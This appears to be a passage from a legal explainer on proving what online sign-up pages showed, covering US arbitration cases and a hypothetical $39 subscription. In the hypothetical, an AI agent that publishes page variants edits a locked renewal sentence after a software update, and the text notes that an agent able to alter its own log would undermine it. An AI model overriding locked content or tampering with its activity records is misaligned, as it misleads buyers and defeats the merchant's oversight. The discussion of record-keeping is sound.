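Several American companies have lost motions over arbitration clauses because they could not prove what a customer had seen. These clauses send disputes to a private tribunal and often prevent customers from suing together. To enforce one, a company has to prove that the customer agreed to it, which usually depends on how the sign-up page looked.

In *Snow v. Eventbrite*, a 2020 case in California, the ticketing company had six relevant screens: a sign-up page and a purchase page on each of its website, mobile site and app. *If You Want an Enforceable Online Contract* (Goldman, 2020) reports that Eventbrite submitted examples from 2016 and from the time of the lawsuit, and claimed that the screens had looked about the same in between. The first plaintiff had signed up in January 2018. Arnold & Porter (2021) adds that Eventbrite's declaration offered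 "exemplary" versions without stating when each was in effect. The judge thought that one screen would have bound the plaintiff if she had seen it, but denied the motion because Eventbrite had not shown that she had.

The same federal court, the Northern District of California, rejected similar evidence twice in 2025. In *Rushing v. Williams-Sonoma, Inc*, the retailer lost a motion to exclude customers with arbitration agreements from a class action about bedding. It provided a few desktop screenshots covering three periods and none from its apps, and conceded that "minor visual elements" might have changed. One of these was a brightly coloured payment button, which the judge thought could draw a buyer's eye away from the terms.

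In *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Target tried to prove what a customer had agreed to in 2014 by submitting a screen that it said had been similar since October 2022. For his June 2024 purchase, the customer produced his own iPhone screenshot, which showed that he could order without scrolling down to the terms. The judge refused to consider evidence that Target first submitted in its reply. Target and its delivery company, Shipt, lost their motions. A merchant therefore can't count on being allowed to submit missing records after the other side has pointed out the gaps.

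In both 2025 cases, the judges found that the screens the company did produce were not clear enough, so better records alone would not have changed either outcome.

JustAnswer, which charges people for expert answers, did much better at reconstructing its pages. In *Quamina v. JustAnswer LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2024), an executive testified that user records let him "reconstruct exactly" which pages the plaintiffs had seen, and the plaintiffs did not dispute what those pages contained. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the $39 example, because customers paid $1 to $5 for a question and then found they had been enrolled in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month.

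The outcome depended on which version of the page each plaintiff saw. Renee Pettit's page had a bright blue link to the terms just above the button, with a notice that clicking "Confirm now" meant agreeing to them. The judge held her to the arbitration clause. Five other plaintiffs had seen pages with less visible links, and three of those pages had a button labeled only "Connect now". None of the five had to arbitrate. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), noting that "even minor differences" in design may decide such a case.

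Records may also leave it unclear who used a website. In the Southern District of New York's *Cody Pepper, et al*, two plaintiffs denied ever visiting the websites on which they had supposedly accepted an arbitration clause. In August 2022 the court said it could not decide the question on the evidence it had.

Missing screenshots hurt the companies here because the companies had the burden of proof. If a buyer in an American court has to prove that the renewal sentence was missing, the same gap in the records may defeat her claim. This gives a dishonest merchant some reason to keep no records. But deleting records becomes risky once the merchant expects a lawsuit, because a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the merchant if it destroyed the data to keep it from the other side.

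### Records that would settle the $39 example

Goldman advises companies to log every change to a sign-up page, however minor, with a dated snapshot, and to record a video if anything on the page moves. He admits this is hard when engineers can change a page without telling the lawyers. An agent that publishes dozens of variants makes keeping these records by hand even harder, but the software can take a snapshot automatically each time it publishes one.

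| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The full text of each variant, with images from a computer and a phone | Could a buyer see the renewal sentence? |
| The variant shown to each buyer, with the time and device | Is she one of the 2,760? |
| The agent's goal, instructions, permissions and locks, and who changed them | Did the merchant try to protect the sentence? |
| Each approval, with the screen the approver saw | Did somebody knowingly accept the deletion? |
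| Alerts and complaints, with the time anyone opened them | When did the merchant or the vendor find out? |
| Software updates | Did an update break the lock? |

Saved code is not a substitute for images, because the same code can look different later if a font or an outside script changes. Images take up too little storage to justify not keeping them. At about one megabyte each, a computer image and a phone image of each of the 200 variants would take up 400 megabytes, and a short line of text for each of the 70,000 visitors in the example would add perhaps another seven. Privacy is a better reason to limit what is kept, since the merchant does not need identifying details about the 66,840 visitors who bought nothing.

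For the others, the record both proves the breach and saves money. Of the 3,160 people who ordered, 400 saw the renewal sentence. A merchant that can't tell which customers saw it may have to refund everyone's first month, which costs an extra 400 × $39 = $15,600.

### How the same log helps and hurts the merchant

Suppose the log shows that an employee locked the renewal sentence on 1 March and tested the lock. At 3 a.m. on 14 March, the vendor installed an update, and the agent immediately published a page without the sentence. An alert reached the head of growth the next morning, and she opened it at 9:14. She restored the page exactly three days later.

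The log entries before 9:14 on 15 March strongly support the merchant. They show that the merchant took precautions, which could defeat a negligence claim or support a due-diligence defence. They also show that the agent edited locked text straight after an update, which the merchant needs to prove if the vendor promised in its documentation that this wouldn't happen. But the entries from 9:14 onwards prove that a senior employee knew about the deletion and left the page up.

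At 92 orders a day, about 116 people ordered before she opened the alert and 276 afterwards. The merchant could reasonably ask the vendor to cover the first group's initial charges of $4,524. The vendor would say that the other $10,764 was the merchant's fault. A court might not divide the loss this way, since a working lock would have prevented the defects in the later orders too.

The log can help prove what the page said only if people trust it. If the agent can edit its own history, or an employee can change a timestamp, the buyer's lawyer will use that to challenge the log. A daily copy in storage that neither the agent nor employees can alter would answer most of that criticism.

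### When only the vendor has the log

A merchant may have only a dashboard showing that "Variant B" increased orders by 15%, while the wording of Variant B and the log of who saw it are on the vendor's servers. As of late 2026, there was no known court decision about a log held only by the vendor.

In Europe, the merchant would probably still bear the burden of proof, because Article 6(9) places it on the trader and contains no exception for information held by a supplier. The merchant would have to rely on its contractual right to the log, if it negotiated one. Otherwise, it could ask a court to order disclosure, but by then the vendor may have deleted the data on its normal schedule.

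The vendor also has a reason to be slow in handing over its log. A log that shows a failed lock exposes the vendor to a claim from the merchant, and perhaps from every other merchant that received the same update. The vendor will probably hand the log over quickly if it shows that the merchant ignored an alert.

A buyer is in the weakest position, since she may not know the vendor exists. In an American lawsuit she can demand from the merchant any records it has a legal right to obtain, and she can subpoena the vendor for the rest. Few people would do this for $39, though a class action lawyer or a regulator might. Otherwise she has to rely on her own evidence, such as a confirmation email that doesn't mention renewal or a screenshot like the one in the Target case. A public web archive may have saved a copy of the page that week, but it can't show which variant she saw.
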